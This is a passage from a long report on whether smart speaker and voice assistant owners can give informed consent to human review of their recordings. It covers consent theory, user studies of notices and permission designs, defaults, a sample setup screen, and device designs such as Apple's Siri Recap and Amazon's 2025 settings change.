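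Each group had only about 50 parents, and after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the slides reliably beat only one other format, which was not the plain text. The quiz was also harder than what a speaker owner faces, since parents had to remember six things at once. Across all groups, 78.2% of parents got the easiest question right on the first attempt and 32.4% the hardest, so about a fifth still missed the easiest point soon after reading the policy.

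In three of the six groups, parents could agree to the policy whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed the quiz, 107 agreed (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who passed. A company that recorded only the clicks could not have told who had passed the quiz. Understanding the policy seems to have changed hardly anyone's mind, perhaps because the website looked harmless and the parents were only playing a role. The experiment therefore cannot show whether speaker owners who understood human review would refuse it.

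### Consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet

In a 2014 essay on big data, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued that the detail people need for an informed decision would overwhelm even "savvy users", because data practices are "volatile and indeterminate". Companies change partners, and analysts find new patterns. Companies can also change their terms, and Solove cites a study of 122 leading websites that all reserved the right to do so unilaterally. Researchers can already estimate a speaker's mood or some illnesses from voice recordings and may learn to estimate more, so people who agree to be recorded can't weigh the risk of inferences that no one has made yet.

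But an owner can consent to a present use of a recording without knowing its future uses. As O'Neill argued, consent covers only the act that the company described, so it does not extend to uses the owner was not told about. Unknown uses invalidate her consent entirely only if the company asks her to agree to any use at all, which Solove compares to a blank check.

The company can then ask again whenever it wants to do something new. This works badly if every company does it. The European Data Protection Board wants a separate opt-in for each purpose, but also warns of "click fatigue", in which people stop reading the questions they are answering. Solove concludes that consent becomes less reliable as privacy law relies on it more.

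In a 2019 article, the American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued that digital consent works best when requests are rare, when people can easily imagine the harm, and when they have a reason to take each request seriously. Cookie banners meet none of these conditions. A request to let strangers hear what happens in someone's bedroom comes much closer to meeting them, as long as the company seldom makes it.

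### Whether one answer can cover every later conversation

If the company asks only once, at setup, the owner has to answer for conversations she has not had yet. *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) studied how people decide whether to share a conversation. In January 2019 the researchers asked 178 Americans to imagine an assistant that listened all the time, without a wake word, and offered help based on what it heard. Each participant listened to a real conversation of about two minutes, recorded for linguistic research, and imagined being one of the speakers. Participants then suggested services the assistant could offer, such as booking a doctor's appointment, and decided whether each one could use the conversation.

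Participants refused for 47% of the services, allowed part of the conversation for 25%, and allowed all of it for 28%. They were less willing to share conversations they found more sensitive. The researchers estimated that each step up the sensitivity scale cut the odds of a more permissive answer by about a fifth. This effect was only just statistically significant, and participants' comfort with the service mattered much more, with each step up in comfort roughly doubling the odds.

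Each participant heard only one conversation, so the study does not show that people change their minds from one conversation to the next. Nearly a third of participants allowed some services and refused others. Tabassum and colleagues attribute this to the conversations they heard, but the differences in each person's answers must have come from the services. The effect of sensitivity also comes from comparing different people who heard different conversations. A single answer would have been enough for the 39% who allowed every service and the 30% who refused them all, at least for the conversation they heard. For the rest, a single yes or no would have been wrong for some services.

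Even so, the results are a reason to doubt consent that people give while thinking only of asking for songs or weather forecasts. About 74% of participants rated the conversation they heard as somewhat or very sensitive, although these were ordinary conversations between friends, relatives and couples. An owner who thinks only of such requests has not considered whether she would share a conversation about her health, which a false activation might pick up.

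People can still agree in advance to a range of events without knowing which will happen. A couple who hire a wedding photographer agree to pictures of future moments, including embarrassing ones, and their consent is valid because they know roughly what happens at weddings. An owner's consent at setup can likewise cover a later quarrel, if she had quarrels in mind when she gave it. The company can help by mentioning private conversations in the notice.

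Congress has tried both kinds of consent. The Video Privacy Protection Act used to require a person's consent each time a company disclosed which videos they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed blanket consent lasting up to two years. William McGeveran, a law professor whom Solove cites, objects that people who give blanket consent may forget some films they would rather not disclose, whereas they would think about each film if asked every time.

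Tabassum and colleagues point out that asking permission for every conversation would defeat the purpose of an assistant that is supposed to help without being told to. Asking is more practical for human review, because the company needs permission only for the few recordings it wants people to hear. Suppose that a speaker stores 20 deliberate requests and one accidental clip a day, or about 7,700 clips a year. If the company reviews 0.2% of them, it would have to ask the owner about roughly 15 clips a year, and she could play each one before answering. The company would get worse data, since owners would probably refuse to share the accidental clips that engineers find most useful, but consent would still be possible.

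### Whether people are free to refuse

Nissenbaum doubts that people freely choose to exchange their information for online services, because giving up social, commercial and financial life may be too great a sacrifice. This is convincing for a bank account or a phone, but less so for a smart speaker, which most American adults managed without in 2019. Almost 41% had access to one that year, according to Tabassum and colleagues. The worry applies better to people who find a speaker in their office or depend on voice control.

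Companies can also raise the price of refusing. Strausz (2025), in *Consumer Consent Regulation*, argues that a legal right to refuse is ineffective on its own, because firms can commit to making unattractive offers to customers who use it. For example, a company could charge $50 for a speaker if the buyer allows human review and $150 if she does not. Buyers would be free to refuse, but few would. Sylwestrzak (2026), in *The Behavioural Implementation of Privacy Regulation*, examined consent screens in Poland, France and the Netherlands, along with a global benchmark, and found that how hard it is to refuse also depends on how the screen presents the choice. Richards and Hartzog describe "malicious interfaces" that companies use to "coerce, wheedle, and manipulate" people into agreeing.

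However, companies could make all of these decisions differently. After Apple made sharing Siri audio optional in 2019, an owner could say no and keep using Siri. Whether owners can refuse freely therefore depends on each product's terms, and bad terms in some products don't show that nobody could ever consent to an always-listening device.

People may also stop thinking of refusal as an option. Schroeder, Haug and Gewald (2022), in *Data Privacy Concerns Using mHealth Apps and Smart Speakers*, gave ten people in southern Germany, aged 46 to 70, an Alexa speaker for six months and interviewed them before and after. Ten others tested a health app. Participants were worried about their privacy at first, but the worry faded fairly quickly and ended in resignation. The risk they mentioned most often was more personalised advertising.

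The participants were volunteers with an interest in technology, the speakers were free, and any participant could have unplugged theirs. Their resignation does not show that they would have lost much by refusing.

### What one person's consent does to others

The owner of a speaker cannot consent for her guests, flatmates or strangers. In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that a decision to share data mainly concerns the person who shares it. Solove notes that many algorithms look for patterns across many people's data. Recordings from a thousand owners who agreed could therefore help a company draw conclusions about the voice of someone who refused.

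This is a good reason to limit what an owner may agree to, but it does not show that she failed to agree. A man who sells his field to a quarry has consented to the sale, even if his neighbours have a strong case for stopping it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explores whether citizens' assemblies could give collective consent where asking each person is infeasible. An assembly might set rules for note-taking watches in cafes, but for a barista who had voted against them, the rules would be more like a law than like her own consent.

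### The consent dilemma and murky consent

Most of the critics want to replace the present system, but they disagree about what should take its place. In 2013 Solove described a "consent dilemma". He argues that consent does not work, but that doing without it does not work either, because the government would then have to decide which uses of data to allow, and some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services.

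His way out, which he proposed in 2024, is "murky consent". The law would stop treating most clicks as full consent and would treat them as a weak, provisional licence that regulators could find invalid. A company that relied on murky consent would have four duties:

- to obtain it without trickery, and by stronger methods where the risk is higher
- to avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations
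- to put people's interests before its own
- to avoid exposing them or society to unreasonable risk.

The duty about expectations would probably matter most for accidental recordings. Solove holds that if people would not reasonably expect a use, a company cannot justify it by adding a line to its privacy notice, even if customers have to opt in. In 2019 a company that had disclosed human review only deep in its policy would have failed this test, because most owners expected software, not people, to process their recordings. In 2026 the same company could argue that everybody has heard about human reviewers. Solove tries to prevent this argument by asking what people would agree to if they could really choose, but a regulator would have to guess the answer.

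Solove also warns that better consent screens could backfire, because a record of consent might embolden a company to use the data more aggressively. He offers no measurements to support this, and Apple is a counterexample, since it also restricted who could listen when it switched to asking for consent in 2019.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, object that scholars who tolerate murky consent have not seriously considered how to make consent real. They propose that the law recognise consent only if the company can produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms that matter. They argue that this is affordable, since companies already test their staff in online ethics courses. Both also worked on the experiment with parents, which partly supports each side. Slides and quizzes appeared to help, but nearly half of the parents who saw the slides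 had still not passed after two attempts. A speaker company that applied this standard would have to leave many willing customers out of human review, although it could still sell them the speaker.

*Consent as Friction* (Guggenberger, 2024) argues that consent requirements are useful because they hinder companies. Some American states require a strict form of consent for collecting biometric data, and Guggenberger credits these laws with discouraging companies from collecting and using it. If that is right, requiring separate consent for human review of recordings could protect smart speaker owners even if few of them understood the question, because some companies would decide that the recordings were not worth the trouble.

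The failure of consent can also be used to argue for asking people less often. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, cites the limits of consent in arguing that companies should rely more on other legal grounds, such as contractual necessity and legitimate interest. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, also finds consumer consent arguably empty, but objects that it shifts the work of gathering information, and eventually the liability for bad results, from firms to individuals. A lawmaker who agreed with Corren might restrict what Amazon may do with an accidental recording, while one who agreed with CIPL might let Amazon have people listen to it without asking the device's owner.

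### Three conclusions and one sentence at setup

The argument might show that consent to an always-listening device is impossible in principle, that it is possible but missing in practice today, or that only owners can give it. We can see which is right by imagining a speaker that displays one sentence during setup: "Strangers may hear recordings that this speaker makes by accident."

Suppose an owner reads the sentence, pictures a stranger hearing her argue with her husband, and decides she does not mind. She knows who may listen and to what, and she intends to allow it. She does not know where the reviewer works or how long the company keeps the clip, but these details matter less to most people. If she thinks the chance of anyone ever hearing her is one in a million, when it could be about one in two over a year, she has misunderstood something that might change her mind, and the company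 should add a second sentence giving the odds. If she still agrees after reading it, she has given informed consent.

One such owner is enough to refute the claim that consent is impossible in principle. The leading critics do not make that claim. Solove accepts that clear consent is possible in some circumstances, and Nissenbaum wrote in 2011 that notice and consent might be the best approach available until better assurances developed.

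However, the owner's consent only lets people listen to accidental recordings. It does not let the company analyse her voice for signs of depression or sell the clips. Her consent is also less free if the only button on the screen is labelled "Continue". A second button that let her refuse human review and keep using the speaker would solve that problem.

Other owners will press "Continue" without reading even one sentence. The sentence would let every owner who can read it give informed consent, but the company could not tell how many had done so.

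Devices on sale in 2026 fall short of the imagined speaker because neither Amazon nor Apple tells owners plainly that people may hear accidental recordings. Most owners have therefore probably not given informed consent to human review of those recordings. The evidence for this comes mostly from North America and Europe. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) found that 94% of the 85 studies with human participants recruited them only or mainly in those regions. The other five studied people in India, Brazil and South Korea.

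The sentence at setup does not inform guests, who never see the screen, but some people other than the owner could still consent. The owner's husband can read the sentence too, and the company could allow human review only if every adult in the home agreed. The owner could also ask a friend who visits every week. A plumber who comes once has no practical chance to answer. Since the company cannot easily tell whose voices are in a clip, it could still send the plumber's words to a reviewer even if everyone in the household had agreed.

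## Better notices and consent controls: what tests have found

One honest sentence on a setup screen could be enough for a smart speaker's owner to give informed consent to human review, but only if she reads it. Researchers have looked for designs that make people more likely to notice such a choice, or that offer it at a better moment. Much of this work concerns outside developers of voice assistant apps (which Amazon calls skills), and in two of the main experiments, researchers assumed that people could trust the device's maker with all their speech. With human review, the worry is the maker itself, because it lets strangers listen. The experiments therefore show how people respond to different kinds of request, but not how many owners would refuse human review.

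### Permissions in an app store

Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, built a mock app store for a fictional assistant that listens all the time. They asked 214 people which of its 18 apps, including a calendar, a recipe finder and a "swear jar" that counted expletives, they would install if someone gave them the device. Each person visited the store twice, under a different privacy condition each time. With no protection, every app heard everything. With a topic limit, an app heard only speech on its subject, such as travel for a flight-booking app. With a network limit, the assistant processed speech itself and sent an app's developer only what the app needed, such as a destination and a price.

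| Average number of apps installed | First visit | Second visit | Second visit, people who had looked at any app's permissions | Second visit, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Topic limit | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Network limit | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Before the first visit, participants read a description of the protection and answered a question about it, trying again if they got it wrong. On that visit, they installed about as many apps with no protection as with either limit. The protection affected how many apps they installed only on the second visit, when they could compare it with the one they had just seen. Someone setting up a speaker at home is more like a first-time visitor, because she sees only one product's terms.

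Only 62 participants (29%) ever opened the permissions section of any app. On the second visit, their choices depended more on the protection than other participants' choices did. Reading the permissions may not have changed their minds, since people who worry about privacy are probably also more likely to open that section. Still, about 70% of the people who had seen both an unprotected assistant and a protected one preferred the protected one. Liu and Malkin conclude that people skip permissions because of how app stores present them, not because they don't care.

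### Privacy labels

A privacy label puts the main facts in a short standard format, like a nutrition label on food. Phone app stores already use them, but Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, found no widely used equivalent for smart home devices. According to the research they review, how well a label works depends on when people see it, whether it reaches them through the same channel that collects the data, whether it uses text, sound or something else, and whether it comes with a control. A standard format helps people read labels faster and more accurately. If a label offers no real choice, people tend to feel dejected and accept the terms.

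There is little evidence that a label would work on a speaker. The permissions section in Liu and Malkin's store was in effect a label one tap away, and seven in ten people never opened it. In the 2026 experiment with parents and a learning website, highlighting the key points of the privacy policy barely improved understanding. Young people in the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) complained of long, unreadable notices and wanted simpler text, but that does not show they would read it.

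A label also cannot correct a particular person's misunderstanding. Cuadra, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, interviewed five older adults using cards tailored to each person's earlier interviews and device logs. The participants had expressed little worry at first, but the cards brought out more specific concerns. Participants did not know who could access their data, and they had trouble telling the assistant's own functions from outside apps. Five people are too few to show how common these gaps are. A company could not interview every customer, but it could also use people's own logs, by showing an owner, a month after setup, something her speaker had recorded by mistake.

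### Spoken requests

Alexa users once had to open a phone app to share their name or address with a skill. In 2021 Amazon allowed skills to ask for this permission aloud. In Amazon's example, a woman asks a ride-hailing skill for a car. The skill explains that it needs her name, location and phone number, and Alexa asks for her permission and tells her to answer "I approve" or "no".

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, describe four problems with this design:

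- Alexa asks again if she has not answered within eight seconds, which leaves her little time to think. She has also already explained where she wants to go, and refusing will probably end the conversation, so she may agree just to avoid starting again with another skill.
- The request takes about twenty seconds, yet she does not learn who developed the skill.
- She can give permission by voice but cannot withdraw it by voice, and Alexa does not mention that she can withdraw it at all.
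- Alexa and the skill speak in the same voice, so a dishonest skill could imitate Alexa's question without her hearing any difference.

These arguments are based on Amazon's documentation and do not show how many people feel rushed. The third problem is the clearest, because the GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

For their 2023 study, Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts in privacy, security and regulation to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent on relevance, usability and how easily companies could act on them. Seven scored very well on all three. The experts agreed that a spoken request should explain how to withdraw, sound clearly different from the skill, require a clear yes and mention any tracking. They also wanted voice commands for withdrawing permission, a published privacy policy for every skill that asks aloud, and regular checks that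 the links to those policies still work. The requirement to mention how long the company keeps the data did not make the final seven. The ratings are a reasonable guide for designers, but experts may misjudge how usable a request is for someone who hears it while busy with something else, such as cooking.

### Permission in the middle of a conversation

If an assistant asks for permission during a conversation instead of at setup, the owner at least knows which words would be shared. Malkin, Wagner and Egelman tested such requests in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (2022), using video calls with 23 pairs of Americans, mostly couples and relatives. Each pair planned a dinner, a weekend and a holiday while an assistant called Alva seemed to listen and put useful information on a screen. If someone wondered whether it was warm in Hawaii, the weather app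 would ask to share the word "Hawaii". A researcher was actually looking up the information by hand, which caused delays of 5 to 25 seconds.

| Version | How it worked | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | An app asked whenever it wanted to use something they had said | Everyone thought there were too many requests |
| Rules | They could also choose "always allow" or "always deny" for one app and one kind of information | Some liked the control, but nearly half were confused about the choices |
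| Learning | Each app asked once or twice, after which the assistant seemed to know their preferences | A slight majority preferred this to rules, but a sizeable minority did not want software to decide |

In each session, an app also made a request unrelated to its purpose. For example, a bedtime story app asked to share the last thing someone had said. Participants approved fewer than a quarter of these requests, and when they did, it was mainly because they were not paying attention or had got used to agreeing. This is a good result, but they had been answering requests for only a few minutes, and a household would probably do worse after a year. A dishonest app might also need only one mistaken approval. If a household approved a fifth of improper requests, an app that made five would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.8^5), assuming each answer was independent.

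Most participants assumed that an odd request meant the assistant had misheard them, not that an app was spying on them, and one blamed their own accent. Participants usually refused ordinary requests because they did not need the service just then. This is a problem for the learning version, which could mistake "I know the way" for "don't share my location".

Many participants liked the idea of a fourth version, which they had not tried, in which the assistant would approve every request automatically and let them check the list afterwards. Malkin and colleagues expect this to protect people poorly, since only a minority opened the review screen during the sessions, mostly out of curiosity. They also doubt that any of the three versions they tested would be acceptable in a real product. They recommend instead that users switch on continuous listening only for particular conversations or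 short periods, and that the assistant block financial information and other sensitive subjects by default. This seems sensible, but it is also untested, and five participants said they would forget to turn the listening off.

### Dashboards of stored recordings

Google's My Activity page lists what Google Assistant has stored and lets people delete it. For *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control*, Sharma and Mondal (2021) studied 80 Americans who used the Assistant on Android phones and agreed to share their stored data. Software processed the data, so no researcher listened to the recordings. Half of the participants had heard of the page, and only three visited it more than once a month.

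Participants rated the ease of finding things on the page at about 4 out of 5. The difficulty is the amount of data. The typical participant had more than 800 stored items, counting audio clips, transcripts and locations, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than two hours.

Participants were uncomfortable with Google having 17.7% of the audio clips and transcripts they were shown. The researchers chose many of these because software had flagged them as possibly sensitive, so the share for all stored items could differ. However, participants objected to flagged items about as often as to unflagged ones, so the software was not good at finding the recordings that bothered them. Participants rated the software's accuracy at 2.67 out of 5.

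Even so, 65% thought the software helped them find sensitive data. Sharma and Mondal also report that showing people even one sensitive item made them 80% likely to control their data, which overstates the result. The figure comes from 36 participants who had seen at least one item that the software had sorted fairly accurately and that they were not fully comfortable sharing. Of these, 29 found the software helpful, which doesn't show that they deleted anything. A better dashboard might help people delete old recordings, but human reviewers may already have heard them.

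### Microphone switches

A switch on the device stops the recording, and a guest can use it without the owner's account. For *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022) asked 261 people to imagine having a private conversation with a friend in a hotel room that had a voice assistant. Each person saw one of six designs, which paired a microphone control (a physical switch or a button in a phone app) with a way of showing whether the microphone was off (a light, the app, or a plug that visibly disconnected behind a transparent cover).

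People rated the physical switch 10.7 points higher for usability on a 100-point scale, and they also felt more in control and trusted it more. How the device showed its state made no significant difference. A visibly unplugged microphone did no better than a light, which is surprising because unplugging it is much better proof that nothing is listening.

The participants judged pictures and descriptions without pressing a switch, so the experiment measured how much they trusted each design, not whether they would use it or whether it deserved their trust. A button that cuts the microphone's power can look identical to one that only signals the software to stop listening. People also rarely use the mute buttons that speakers already have. A switch can't block human review alone, because an owner who turns off the microphone to avoid reviewers can't ask for the weather forecast either.

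### Opt-in and opt-out for human review

A separate setting for human review avoids that problem, but most people may never change it, so the default matters a great deal. Apple leaves Improve Siri & Dictation off unless people agree to it at setup or, according to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, when they first use Siri, Dictation or Translate on a device. OpenAI does the reverse for personal ChatGPT accounts. According to its undated help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, it uses these conversations for training unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off protects only new conversations, and Voice mode has a separate control. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business and education customers, who have more bargaining power.

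Apple's "Improve Siri & Dictation" and OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" are both named after their benefit, so users can't tell from the names that a person may hear or read what they share. Apple explains this in the text accompanying its setting. OpenAI's setting covers training, so turning it off may not stop people from reading chats, as contractors did in Project Lily.

The default setting can determine whether people's recordings are reviewed against their wishes. Suppose that 30 of 100 owners object to human review, and that 80 of the 100 never change a setting, whatever their views. If review is on by default, the company will let strangers listen to 24 people who object. If review is off by default, the company will review nobody who objects. It will also lose the recordings of 56 owners who would not have minded, but this does not wrong them.

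Defaults also make it hard to tell what people want. Website owners can signal that AI companies may not train on their pages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that, on lists of Czech and Slovak sites, about three quarters of these opt-outs came from one platform's default. Similarly, ChatGPT users who have left training on may not have made a deliberate choice to allow it.

Apple does not appear to have published the share of users who opt in, nor OpenAI the share who opt out. In March 2025, Amazon ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that let an Echo process commands without sending the audio to the cloud, and said that less than 0.03% of customers used it (SecurityWeek, *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*). That figure understates use among customers who had the option, because it worked on only three models, in the United States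 and in English. If one customer in twenty had a suitable device, up to 0.6% of those who could use the option did so. That is still very few, but the figure does not measure how many people knew the option existed. Amazon moved the option's users to a setting that stops it from saving their recordings, but their audio now goes to the cloud.

Finding a setting takes effort even for people who know what they are looking for. In autumn 2025, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha timed three young adults as they turned off voice history (*Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, 2026). The participants took an average of 95 seconds with Google Home, 103 with Alexa and 140 with Siri, whose control is outside the Siri menu. On Alexa, the change could take up to 36 hours to take effect. A test this small can reveal a confusing menu, but three people are too few for a reliable average.

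Owners must also rely on the company to respect their choice. In February 2022, MacRumors' *iOS 15.4 Beta 2 Fixes Bug That Caused Some iPhones to Record* described a bug that had sent Apple some Siri recordings from people who had opted out. Their settings would presumably have looked correct.

### How often to ask

Asking for consent only once may leave a company with an outdated answer, but asking constantly risks click fatigue. Five minutes of constant requests annoyed all the pairs who talked to Alva.

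There is little evidence about how often companies should ask users to renew consent. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which concerns AI features in messaging apps, recommends that companies renew consent periodically and ask separately about using a feature and about training on what people do with it. Seymour and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an assistant could check in with users weeks or months after they agree. But when they asked their expert panel about regular renewal a year later, it was not among the seven requirements the experts clearly supported.

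A company could collect its requests for human review in a monthly message and let the owner play each clip before deciding. Nobody seems to have tested this, but at roughly 15 clips a year it would be a much lighter burden than the Alva participants faced.

Companies can also use consent questions to wear people down. An expert panel member who worked in security complained that cookie rules had led to companies "using long lists to discourage users from opting out". Seymour and colleagues cite research showing that the design of a consent screen significantly affects how many people accept, which makes acceptance poor evidence of what people want. Some researchers therefore suggest letting people set general rules in advance or have someone they trust decide for them, but in one study about half of users still wanted to decide for themselves.

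### A vague sentence rewritten

Suppose that a speaker company's policy contains the sentence "We may use your recordings to improve our services." The company could replace it with this screen during setup:

> May people listen to some of your recordings?
>
> This speaker sometimes records by mistake, when nobody is talking to it. Our staff and contractors listen to about 2 in every 1,000 recordings, including mistakes. In a home that makes 20 recordings a day, that is about 15 a year.
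>
> We delete recordings after 18 months, but keep the ones people have heard for up to 3 years.
>
> The speaker works just as well if you say no. You can change your answer in Settings, under "People who listen", or by telling the speaker, "Stop people listening to my recordings."
>
> Yes, people may listen / No, software only

The company is imaginary, but its review rate is close to the rates Google and Apple (2019) reported. Some parts of the screen have better support than others.

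| Part of the notice | Reason to include it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People listen | Smart speaker owners in a 2019 survey accepted "improving" the assistant more often than they accepted human review | Fairly good, since they judged their own recordings |
| Mistakes | Reviewers have heard many accidental recordings | Good evidence that this happens, but no test of whether mentioning it changes people's answers |
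| 15 a year | People may mistake 0.2% of recordings for a 0.2% chance that anyone will ever hear them | Arithmetic only |
| How long | Fewer than half of owners in 2019 knew that companies kept recordings indefinitely, and De Clark and colleagues recommend exact periods | Good evidence of the gap, but no test of this remedy |
| Refusing by voice | The expert panel wanted people to be able to withdraw permission from skills by voice | Expert opinion |
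| Two buttons side by side | Liu and Malkin's participants acted on privacy when they could compare two versions | Indirect |

The notice is just over 100 words long. Most people could read it in half a minute, but saying it aloud would take about 40 seconds, which is too long for a spoken request followed by an eight-second wait. Judging by the parents' quiz results, some readers won't remember all the facts in it, so the question about people listening comes first. An owner who reads only that line and the buttons will still know what she is choosing.

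The label "No, software only" also has to be true. Apple could not use it today, because people may review some Siri transcripts whether or not the owner has opted in. Seymour and colleagues quote the British data protection regulator's guidance that asking for consent is misleading if the company would process the data anyway. A company in Apple's position could stop reviewing the transcripts of people who refuse, or change the label to "No, but people may read what you said".

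## Protections that do not depend on consent

If a device keeps its recordings inside the home, the company's contractors cannot listen to them. It then matters much less whether the owner read, understood or remembered the setup screen, and her guests get the same protection. Engineers can build such limits into a device, and lawmakers can impose them on every company.

### How Apple's watch processes a conversation

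Apple's 2026 watches listen to far more speech than an Echo does, but Apple receives none of the sound. Siri Recap, the feature that summarises the wearer's conversations, works in seven steps, according to Apple and the passages of its privacy paper quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*:

1. A small model on the watch's chip checks whether anyone nearby is talking. It does not transcribe anything.
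2. If it detects a conversation, the sound flows into a buffer in the Secure Exclave, a sealed-off part of the chip that the operating system, the apps, the wearer and Apple cannot read.
3. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to the Secure Exclave of the wearer's iPhone. The phone decrypts it there and turns it into text, and both devices delete the sound.
4. The phone condenses the text to less than half its length. It drops filler, repetition and signs of tone, and keeps the topics.
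5. The phone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for AI tasks that it does not run on the phone. Some context goes with it.
6. The servers write a summary, send it back encrypted and delete what they received.
7. The summary appears in the Siri app. It deletes itself after up to seven days unless the wearer saves it.

An Echo streams audio to Amazon once its wake-word detector triggers, but an Apple Watch sends audio only to the wearer's own phone. Apple therefore has no recording on its servers for a reviewer to play or a thief to steal. Apple also says that none of its staff can read the text on Private Cloud Compute.

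In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a forensic analyst who examines Apple devices explains why hardware that keeps sound away from Apple is more convincing than a privacy policy. A policy works only if staff and software follow it. A bug like the one that overrode some Siri users' opt-outs in 2022 would do less harm on a device with such hardware.

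The wearer still has to trust that Apple built the chip and the servers as it describes. Apple invites security researchers to inspect Private Cloud Compute. Owners can also turn on a log of the requests their devices send there, including those from the watch, as Apple explains in its notice on Apple Intelligence. The log records what left the phone, but not what the servers did with it.

### What the design leaves open

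The text has to be readable at some point for the servers to summarise it, so Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) rates the design as distinctly less secure than doing everything on the phone. The phone also sends context, which can include calendar entries, what the phone is playing, and a rough location such as "home" or "grocery store", but not exact coordinates.

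The summaries are a new kind of risk, because before Siri Recap most people had no written digest of a week's conversations. Someone who got into the phone through malware could read all the summaries, and so could a jealous husband who knew the passcode. He would probably be more interested in them than any contractor.

The guarantee also covers only what the watch summarises. Under Apple's notice for ordinary Siri requests, people may still review some transcripts.

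The seven steps do not include checking whether the other people in the conversation agree, and the strangers in Cox's cafe test had not agreed. Encryption does not help the barista, who would object to a customer having the summary. Other makers leave this problem to the wearer. Plaud, which sells AI recorders, tells its users to get whatever consent the law requires, according to the forensic analyst.

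The summaries are also sometimes wrong. Cox's partner said the summary of his therapy session was inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). Tangermann's *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (2026) describes a test by Victoria Song of The Verge, whose watch summarised TikTok videos as though they were part of her life. Software can make mistakes when it transcribes, condenses and summarises. If each step got 97% of statements right, independently of the others, about 91% would be right after all three (0.97³). Dropping tone probably causes errors too, since a sarcastic "great, another meeting" looks like praise without it.

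Song traced some of the errors to Apple's decision, made for privacy, not to train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice. As a result, the watch has trouble telling whether she is taking part in a conversation, and it captures more about other people. If the watch could recognize her voice, it could ignore every conversation in which she stayed silent, which would have protected the barista's other customers. Apple would have had to create a voice profile, but only of the wearer, who could agree to it.

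### Amazon's change of March 2025

Amazon moved in the opposite direction when it ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that let some Echo speakers process the audio of requests on the device. It emailed the setting's users on 14 March 2025, and since 28 March the audio of every command has gone to Amazon's cloud.

According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, one of the two reasons Amazon gave in its email was that it was adding generative AI features that rely on "the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". A cheap speaker cannot run a large language model, so Amazon has a good reason to send requests to the cloud, but this does not explain why they have to be sent as audio. Siri Recap also uses a model in the cloud, and Apple sends it text.

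Three Echo models could already process requests themselves, even if an iPhone is much more powerful than an Echo. *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* quotes Amazon's help page, which also shows that people who used the setting went without live translation and a few other features, and that their speakers still sent sound to the cloud for calls, messages and announcements. Amazon could have kept offering them the setting and withheld the new AI features as well.

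The second reason, that very few customers used the setting, is more persuasive, because maintaining separate software for so few people costs money. Besides the three models Amazon listed, several other Echo speakers could use the setting if one of the three was on the same home network, though few people would buy a second speaker for that.

Privacy protection did change for these customers, although Amazon said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that it designs Alexa to protect privacy "and that's not changing". Under the setting that replaced theirs, Amazon receives the audio and deletes it after handling the request, according to The Washington Times (2025). That should keep their clips away from reviewers, but they now depend on Amazon to delete audio it never received before. They also lost some personalisation features, The Conversation (2025) reported. Someone who had bought an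 Echo because of the old setting could accept the new terms or stop using a speaker she had already paid for.

### Keeping recordings for less time

A company that needs to receive recordings can still limit how long it keeps them. Suppose a household makes 20 requests and one accidental recording a day. If the company keeps everything for 18 months, it will hold about 11,500 clips at a time. If it keeps them for a week, it will hold 147, and a hacker, a court or a future owner of the company could get only those.

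Short retention is also the best answer to the worry that nobody can consent to uses that companies have not yet invented, because a company cannot run a new kind of voice analysis on a clip it has already deleted. But retention limits do little about human review, because a company can send a clip to a contractor the day it arrives.

Deletion also has to cover every copy. A company can delete a recording and keep the transcript, or keep a model trained on both. US regulators accused Amazon of doing something similar with children's recordings.

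### Improving the software without customers' clips

To prevent accidental recordings, companies need examples of sounds that fool the detector, but these do not have to come from customers who never knew about the review. The two laboratory studies of 2020 found hundreds of such sounds without recording anyone at home. Engineers could also generate a phrase such as "a lesson" in thousands of synthetic voices.

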